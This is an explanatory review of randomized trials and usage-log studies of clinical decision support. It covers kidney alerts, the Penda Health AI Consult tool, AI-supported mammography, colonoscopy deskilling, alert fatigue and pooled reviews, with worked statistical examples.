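The earlier alert had given no advice about the individual patient. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested one that prompted clinicians to stop drugs that may harm the kidneys. The 5,060 patients, at four hospitals, were taking at least one of three kinds of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain drugs for blood pressure and heart failure, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid.

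Within a day, clinicians had stopped at least one of these drugs for 61.1% of the alert group and 55.9% of the control group. The primary outcome, again worsening injury, dialysis or death, occurred in 23.1% of the alert group and 25.3% of the control group. The relative risk was 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01. This result looks more promising than the earlier trial's, but it is still compatible with no effect.

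If the benefit came from stopping the drugs, it should have been largest where the alert changed practice most, which was among patients on the blood-pressure drugs. Clinicians stopped those drugs for 71% of patients with the alert and 62% without it, but outcomes were no better. The alert could change little for patients on the painkillers, because clinicians were already stopping them for 79% of patients without it.

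Only patients on proton pump inhibitors, a subgroup the researchers had planned to examine, seemed to benefit. The primary outcome occurred in 27% of these patients with the alert and 31% without it (relative risk 0.88, interval 0.79 to 0.98). Clinicians stopped the drug for only 22% of those with the alert and 17% of those without it. So for every hundred patients, the alert led clinicians to stop the drug for about five more, and about four fewer had a bad outcome. To explain the whole benefit, stopping an acid-reducing drug would have to prevent a bad outcome in four of those five patients, which is hard to believe. Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the drug accounts for about 11% of the effect, with an interval from 3% to 45%. The rest may come from other things the alert led clinicians to do, or from chance.

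### AI Consult and the uneven clinics

The language-model adviser at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya had a much larger effect on experts' grades for the process of care. The experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool, as described earlier, and also found the notes more complete (odds ratio 1.68, interval 1.24 to 2.27). But treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures (2.2% against 2.0%) and less common after adjustment, and neither difference was clear.

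Agweyu and colleagues had research assistants, who did not know who had been in which group, telephone patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Two family physicians, who didn't know either, then judged whether each reported problem counted as treatment failure, and a third settled any disagreement they could not resolve. Failure could mean death, lingering symptoms, an unexpected need for emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. In Donabedian's terms, the last two are faults of process, so even this trial's main outcome measure is partly a process measure.

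The raw and adjusted figures probably disagree because of the uneven spread of patients across clinics. With only about six clinicians per clinic, randomization balanced their number overall but left large imbalances at single clinics. The clinic called Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failure was more common at clinics that happened to have more AI-group patients, the tool would look worse than it was. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

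| | AI group: failures | Control group: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at one clinic and a fifth at the other, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because two-thirds of its patients attended the clinic with sicker patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare patients with and without the tool within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues did something close to this in their main analysis, using a model that gave every clinic and every clinician a separate baseline risk.

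The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use. The explanation is still an inference, because the paper gives no failure rates for individual clinics, and a few clinicians with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect. The estimates favour the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than separate estimates would be, because the model estimates each clinic's result partly from the others, which pulls all 16 towards their average.

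### Whether a modest benefit is still possible

The best adjusted estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues argue that a benefit like this could be real even though the trial did not confirm it. Clinicians fully followed the tool's red alerts in only about a fifth of cases and received no reward for doing so. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so it had less to improve than many other clinics. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and may have picked up ideas from each other. Better reasoning also makes little difference to patients who would recover anyway, and Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves.

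These points are fair, but some of the trial's own results count against them. Besides the experts' grades, the researchers counted specific actions, and most did not change. Among 5,582 adults, clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% with the tool and 5.5% without it (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.67 to 1.08). The tool had no clear effect on the diagnosis of malnutrition in young children, referrals to a nutritionist or incorrect prescribing of malaria drugs. Several of these groups were small, and only 59 patients received a malaria drug. Even so, if diagnosis improved as much as the grades suggest, some of that improvement should probably have appeared in these counts.

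The planners also designed the trial to detect a larger effect, assuming that the tool would halve treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly as they had assumed, although Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than anticipated. The plan was optimistic in assuming a halving, which the confidence interval rules out.

The trial provided very little evidence about the most serious events. In a post hoc comparison, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 controls died or went to hospital, and the interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94. The team decided not to extend the trial because studying such events would require so many more patients.

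It is also uncertain whether the tool causes harm. The paper's abstract describes the tool as safe, but its discussion notes that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events and that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. The expert panel judged the advice in 4.2% of the red alerts it reviewed to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A review of the tool's 2024 version, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and more than half of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

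Few trials so far have tested language models with real patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite two others from 2026, both of chatbots. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu) discusses one in which the chatbot dealt with patients moving from primary care to a specialist, a different task from advising a clinician. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, October 2026), a review limited to physicians, found only one randomized trial of a language model for open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases.

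### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) is a much narrower task than primary care, and AI clearly changed what doctors found in them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every image. In the AI group, software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with help from the software in detecting suspicious findings. The trial therefore tested a change in how many radiologists read each examination as well as the software's advice.

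According to Sánchez's account of the trial's successive reports, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily benefit patients, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Doctors call the detection of such a cancer overdiagnosis, and it may lead a woman to go through treatment she didn't need.

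Interval cancers come closer to measuring what matters. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. Many come to light because the woman has noticed a symptom. If the extra cancers found at screening are ones that would soon have surfaced, finding them should leave fewer to appear in the interval. The rates per 1,000 women were:

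| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |

The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had designed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. They had set the limit at a 20% increase, and the upper end of the confidence interval fell just inside it. That is a valuable result for a method that saves so much work, since the saving could have led to more missed cancers. It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, though the estimate is in that direction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones, but the researchers present these counts only as description.

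Because the women were assigned at random, the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group. Some of these must be cancers that the standard method would have found later, perhaps at the next screening, and others may be overdiagnosis. For every seven extra cancers found at screening, only about one fewer was diagnosed between screenings, and even that difference may be due to chance. Later screening rounds could help tell the two explanations apart, since cancers found early in the AI group should lower its later totals.

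A similar doubt applies to the trial's rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity means the share of all diagnosed cancers that radiologists found at screening, so it goes up whenever they find more, even if all the extra cancers are harmless. It would still have risen to about 78% if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, so most of the improvement comes from the extra detections rather than from fewer interval cancers.

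Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. Trials of AI in colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, have the same gap. In one with 685 patients, doctors using AI found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in adenomas under a centimetre across, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people later got cancer.

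### Why large trials can still be imprecise

A trial's precision depends less on how many people take part than on how many of them have the outcome.

| Trial | People analysed | People with the main outcome | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury alert | 6,030 | 1,275 | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Drug alert | 5,060 | 1,224 | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |
| AI Consult | 9,347 | 196 | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
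| AI-supported mammography | 105,915 | about 175 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The mammography trial had more than 17 times as many participants as the first kidney trial, but its interval is much wider. For a rare outcome, with *a* cases in one group and *b* in the other, the interval runs roughly from the ratio divided by *f* to the ratio multiplied by *f*, where

f = exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)).

With about 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, *f* is about 1.35, which reproduces the published interval almost exactly. The calculation doesn't use the number of women. A trial needs about 850 cases in each group to bring *f* down to 1.1, which is just enough to distinguish a 10% reduction from no effect. If 2% of patients have the outcome, that means about 85,000 patients in total, or more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, as they may have at Penda.

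Researchers can get more cases by combining several outcomes into one, as the kidney trials and the Kenyan trial did, but the total is then harder to interpret. In the kidney trials, a further rise in a blood test counted as much as a death. At the two non-teaching hospitals, deaths were the main reason the total rose, which the combined figure alone would not have shown.

A 14-day follow-up is also too short to detect some benefits and harms. A clinician who correctly diagnoses high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, and one who stops prescribing needless antibiotics may slow the spread of resistant bacteria. Agweyu and colleagues mention that clinicians who rely on the tool for years could lose some of their own skill.

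But longer follow-up means the results describe an older product. The final mammography results came out three years after the last woman enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in mid-2025 and published in June 2026, when OpenAI already had newer models. They expect newer models to reason better and describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

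A stronger model would not necessarily have changed their result much, because some patients would still have recovered anyway and some clinicians would still have followed only part of its advice. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* provides some direct evidence on the effect of an upgrade in mammography. It compares the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older.

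## Records from alert systems and AI tools in daily use

Hospital software usually records every alert it shows and how the clinician responded, so researchers can study millions of decisions without running a trial. They mostly count overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert without following it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where orders for 5.1 million medicines set off 4.4 million alerts. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% the records give no reason. The researchers individually checked whether the alert or the override was appropriate for only 307 alerts.

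A log records what happened after an alert, but not what would have happened without it. In the trial of drug alerts for kidney patients, for example, clinicians stopped the drugs almost as often without the alert as with it. Nobody could have known this from the alert group's records alone.

### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Many researchers blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop responding appropriately to alerts because they receive too many, or too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that dismissing false alarms can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook the alerts that could prevent harm.

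Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, where clinicians get more information than they have the time or attention to sort through and miss useful alerts among the useless ones. The other is desensitization, where clinicians respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it. A hospital should remove uninformative alerts if the problem is overload, but could retire old alerts or change how they look if the problem is desensitization.

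Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The reminders provide the better test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for that rate to fall.

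If overload matters, clinicians should accept fewer reminders when they have more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts. The researchers had over a million alerts, too many to read and judge individually, so they used repeats to measure uninformative alerts. A repeat was an alert that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats.

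The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders. But acceptance fell, in relative terms, by 30% for each extra reminder per visit (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%) and by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). If one clinician accepts 20% of reminders, an otherwise similar clinician who gets one more per visit would be expected to accept about 14%.

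This fits the overload explanation, but clinicians weren't randomly assigned to receive more or fewer reminders, and cause and effect may run the other way. A clinician who ignores a reminder about an overdue blood test will probably see it again at the patient's next visit, so ignoring reminders can produce more reminders and more repeats. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it. Some of them may have made a decision and stuck to it. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients explains this.

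To test desensitization, they followed 46 clinicians' monthly responses to six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder to give older patients a flu vaccine followed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

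Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization. These clinicians were also used to thousands of alerts a year, so they may have become less responsive to alerts in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for drug allergy alerts at two academic medical centres rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. Overrides may have risen because the clinicians became less attentive or because the alerts became less relevant.

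The evidence for overload is mixed as well. Ancker and colleagues mention that pharmacists' override rate at one hospital fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital switched off irrelevant alerts. But removing alerts that pharmacists were nearly always right to dismiss would lower the rate even if they responded to every remaining alert as before.

### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

Override rates are high nearly everywhere. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about harmful drug interactions. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

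Many of these overrides are correct. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble, or may already have arranged a blood test to check for problems. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. An earlier review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts were judged appropriate. These wide ranges may reflect differences between studies in their alerts, patients and criteria for an appropriate override. Careless grading is an unlikely explanation, since graders within a study agreed well (0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

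Here is an invented example of two hospitals, each with 100 alerts, of which 20 matter:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that matter, followed | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Irrelevant alerts, followed | 0 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Override rate | 80% | 80% |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 80 of 80 (100%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |

Clinicians at Hospital A follow every alert that matters and dismiss the rest, while those at Hospital B follow one alert in five regardless of whether it matters. Both hospitals override 80% of their alerts. Hospital B can look fairly good even on the share of overrides that were appropriate, because most of its alerts are irrelevant and can be safely dismissed. The important figure is the share of relevant alerts that clinicians dismissed, which is 16 of 20 at Hospital B. Researchers can calculate this share only if they also judge the alerts that clinicians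 accepted.

That figure still wouldn't prove fatigue. Clinicians at Hospital B may have ignored alerts from the start because they distrusted the software, or they may not have understood how serious the warnings were. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson et al., 2026) discusses a study in which clinicians wrongly overrode drug interaction alerts more often than other types, although another type had a higher override rate overall. General fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. If the clinicians had underestimated the danger of drug interactions, showing its severity more clearly might help more than cutting the number of alerts.

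Ray and colleagues looked for a better measure in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated how to tell from data whether alert fatigue was present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

One proposal is to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after adjusting for other influences. This would separate fatigue from correct overrides. If a hospital added hundreds of useless alerts and clinicians dismissed them all while still following the important ones, the override rate would rise, but this measure would show no fatigue.

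Nobody has validated the proposal yet, and it would be hard to apply in many hospitals. Experts have to judge a sample of responses from before and after fatigue set in, and a hospital that has used alerts for twenty years may have no baseline from the earlier period. The measure also assumes that fatigue takes time to develop. It would miss clinicians who were overloaded from the first day, because their responses would be poor throughout and show no decline.

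### AI Consult with and without visible alerts

The 2025 study of AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics had a comparison group, so it avoided one of the main weaknesses of usage logs. Penda ran the study as a quality-improvement project over 11 weeks, from the end of January to mid-April. Korom and colleagues report that Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording silent alerts like those in the first kidney trial.

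Penda had designed the tool to limit alert fatigue. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often, so the developers made the threshold more lenient. They also fixed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert made the software review an unfinished note and produce another alert, which could trap a clinician in a cycle of pop-ups.

A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. This table gives the relative reduction in errors with the tool, with 95% confidence intervals:

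| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the later period, this meant one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14.

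Between the two periods, Penda began its campaign of coaching and peer ranking because it saw in the logs that visible alerts were making little difference. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians every week, and training sessions covered real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterward, when the patient might already have collected medicine that the tool would then flag.

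The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then halved, but the change varied widely between clinicians. For the most responsive tenth, the rate fell from 20% or less to zero. For the least responsive tenth, it rose towards the end, and Korom and colleagues think these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. They credit the campaign with much of the tool's effect. The campaign probably helped, but the intervals in the table overlap, and Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. No group had the improved tool without the coaching, so the study cannot separate their effects.

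Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts also gave them a reason to write notes that would clear the alerts, whether or not care improved. Korom and colleagues found a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors when physicians graded the visits, but reductions of 21.5% and 19.1% when two language models did. They acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model would grade well. The physicians' grades are the safer estimate, though they were also based only on the notes.

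Visits were longer in the group with better grades, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients by telephone for this follow-up. The later randomized trial found no clear difference in patient outcomes either.

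One death shows why it matters what a log records. An infant came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The infant died. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them, because the software did not yet record acknowledgements and did not reliably display red alerts.

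The logs also provide some evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check of any part of the notes came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the control group. The same pattern held for treatment alone, where clinicians had received no feedback on the treatment before the first check. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a gain in skill, but clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the tool was less likely to flag red. Penda did not remove the tool to test how well they worked without it.

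### Whether doctors lose skill

The opposite worry is that doctors who get used to help will become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers could therefore compare unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

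The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

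This large drop is worrying because doctors who find adenomas more often prevent more cancers. But no group of doctors went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Sánchez lists season, trends over time and differences between patients as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and in both periods the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

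The doctors may also have been busier in the second period, and doctors who examine many more patients may look less carefully at each. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, counting those done with AI. The second figure leaves out the first colonoscopies at each centre after AI was introduced, so the actual total was higher.

In comments quoted by The Hospitalist, the researchers said they were surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher detection rates to begin with. They took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance would produce the same pattern, since a centre with an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. Chance would not explain the overall drop, but this possibility weakens the case that highly skilled doctors are affected.

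The drop's effect on patients is also unclear. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software on other days and may have got into the habit of waiting for its marks. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was helping them. Such a habit might fade soon after doctors stop using the software. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as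 checking that they have seen the whole bowel wall. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the ability to work without AI. But the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, and patients examined without AI were still less likely to have an adenoma found.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as "hypothesis-generating". They also point out that a trial could report a benefit from AI when doctors have only become worse at working without it. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards in 30% on days with AI and 24% on days without it. A trial comparing the two kinds of day would report a gain of six percentage points, although doctors using AI found adenomas no more often than they did before it arrived.

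In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how well doctors find polyps after they stop using AI. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

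| | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Adjusted odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group clearly gained or lost skill. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, but their study is a weak test of this. The intervals include a moderate loss, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Those doctors were also still gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

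## Pooled trial results and where the benefit is lost

In randomized trials, AI Consult improved clinicians' notes and the first kidney alert changed doctors' orders, but neither clearly helped patients. Reviews that combine many trials can show whether this is typical. Four such reviews, from 2005 to 2020, cover decision support systems going back to the 1970s, most of which followed fixed rules.

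### Counting successful trials

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials from 1973 to 2004, 88 of them randomized. Because the trials measured such different things, the review counted successes instead of averaging results. A trial counted as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured showed a statistically significant improvement, meaning one larger than chance alone would usually produce. The review judged success separately for what practitioners did and for what happened to patients.

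| Type of system | Trials where practice improved | Trials where patient outcomes improved |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders about preventive care | 16 of 21 | 0 of 1 |
| Managing a disease | 23 of 37 | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 | 2 of 19 |
| All | 62 of 97 (64%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

No trial found a benefit on a major outcome such as death. Diagnostic systems, the most similar to today's AI reasoning aids, improved doctors' practice least often, though only ten trials tested them. Reminders did best, probably because they only have to prompt doctors about something they already agree with but have forgotten.

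The count probably exaggerates the gap between practice and outcomes, because small trials often miss real effects. The median trial had 488 patients. If 10% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool, and the tool prevents a quarter of those outcomes, a trial of that size would find a significant difference only about one time in six. Some of the 45 trials that found no improvement for patients may therefore have missed a real one.

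Garg and colleagues also compared trials by who ran them. Practice improved in 51 of the 69 trials run by the system's developers (74%), but in only 5 of the 18 run by independent researchers (28%). Developers may build software that suits their own clinic, train its users well and encourage them to use it, in which case the benefit is real but may not carry over to another hospital. They may also judge the results generously or leave failed trials unpublished, in which case some of the reported benefit never existed. Either way, a hospital that buys the system should expect less benefit than its developers reported.

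In the same year, Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, looked for the features that make a system work. Their 70 randomized trials had a similar success rate, with significant improvements in practice in 68%. They checked for 15 features that experts had often recommended, and found four that independently predicted success:

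- The advice appeared automatically during the clinician's normal work.
- It recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient.
- It arrived at the time and place of the decision.
- It came from a computer. (The review also included systems that did not use one.)

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice.

Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, repeated the analysis with 162 randomized trials from before 2010. They counted a system as effective if it improved either practice or patient outcomes, and 58% did. In six earlier reviews by the same group, practice had improved in 52–64% of trials and patient outcomes in 15–31%. Most of those patient outcomes were indirect measures of health, such as blood pressure. Systems tested after 2000 did no better than older ones, and developers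 were again more likely than outsiders to report success (odds ratio 4.35, 95% confidence interval 1.66 to 11.44).

### How much care improved

Success rates don't show how large the improvements were, because a gain of two percentage points can be statistically significant in a very large trial and a gain of ten can fall short of significance in a small one. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) therefore pooled the gains from 122 trials with usable data, most of them randomized, covering 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial's gain was the number of additional patients in every hundred who received the recommended care when their clinicians had the software.

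The software increased the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, 39.4% of patients received that care, so a gain of that size would raise the share to about 45%, still less than half. Using only the best result from each trial raised the average gain to 8.5 points.

Thirty of the trials also reported yes-or-no clinical outcomes, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure or cholesterol target, had a bleed, returned to hospital or died. The median gain was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from −0.7 to 1.9. So patients did slightly worse with the software in at least a quarter of these trials, although many of these small differences could be due to chance.

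The 0.3 and 5.8 figures come from different sets of trials, and one is a weighted average while the other is a median, so we can't divide them and conclude that about one improved decision in twenty helps a patient. The endpoints also differ in importance. If 2% of patients would otherwise die, a fall of 0.3 points means 15% fewer deaths, which would be a major success. The same change in the share of patients who reach a cholesterol target would hardly matter.

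The average of 5.8 points is also a poor prediction for any particular tool. The best-performing quarter of trials reported gains of between 10 and 62 points. Kwan and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that roughly three-quarters of the variation in results reflects real differences between trials rather than chance. They acknowledge that researchers usually shouldn't pool results that vary this much, and say they did so to show how little the existing trials explain about when decision support works.

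Two factors predicted larger gains. Gains were 13.6 points larger in trials with children than in other trials (7.4 to 19.8), and 3.2 points larger in trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care (0 to 6.4). Accounting for both factors barely changed the unexplained variation.

Only 17 of the 122 trials (14%) considered alert fatigue when designing or delivering the software. Their gains were 1.7 points larger, but the interval ran from −3.5 to 6.8, so it is unclear whether the precaution helped. Reporting had not improved much by 2022. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, reviewed 106 randomized trials, about half of which were also in the 2020 review. About 15% of the trials of alerts measured alert fatigue, and only six of the 106 mentioned what other decision support the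 clinicians already had. In the other 100, a reader can't tell how many other alerts clinicians were seeing. In 57% of the trials, the main outcome was purely a process measure.

### Why the reviews credit different features

The three earlier reviews disagree about what makes a system effective:

| Feature | Garg and colleagues | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
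| Advice appears without the user asking for it | 73% succeeded, against 47% without | 75% succeeded, against none without | No clear difference |
| Advice is part of the patient record or ordering system | No clear difference | Success rate 37 points higher | Odds of success 63% lower |
| User must give a reason for rejecting advice | Not tested | Success rate 41 points higher | Odds of success 11 times as high |

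The findings conflict most sharply on whether it helps to build advice into the software that doctors use for records and orders. Kawamoto and colleagues found that it does, and argued that a system should demand as little effort as possible from clinicians. Roshanov and colleagues found the opposite, and suggest that a prompt is less effective when it appears among many others. The trials in Kawamoto's 2005 review were older, so clinicians in them may have seen fewer prompts. Kwan and colleagues could not settle the question because they included only tools built into the software clinicians routinely used.

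The earlier result may also reflect too little data. A common rule of thumb is that an analysis needs about ten failures for each feature it tests. Kawamoto and colleagues tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, only 23 of which were failures. Roshanov and colleagues calculate that a reliable analysis of that many features would have needed about 460 comparisons. They had 68 failures in their own data and limited their main analysis to six features.

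A more basic problem is that the figures in the table compare tools across different trials. Most of those trials randomly assigned clinicians or patients to a tool or to usual care, not to a tool with or without a particular feature. Tools that share one feature may also be alike in other ways. For example, designers may require doctors to give a reason for rejecting advice only when a warning is especially important, and doctors might have followed those warnings anyway.

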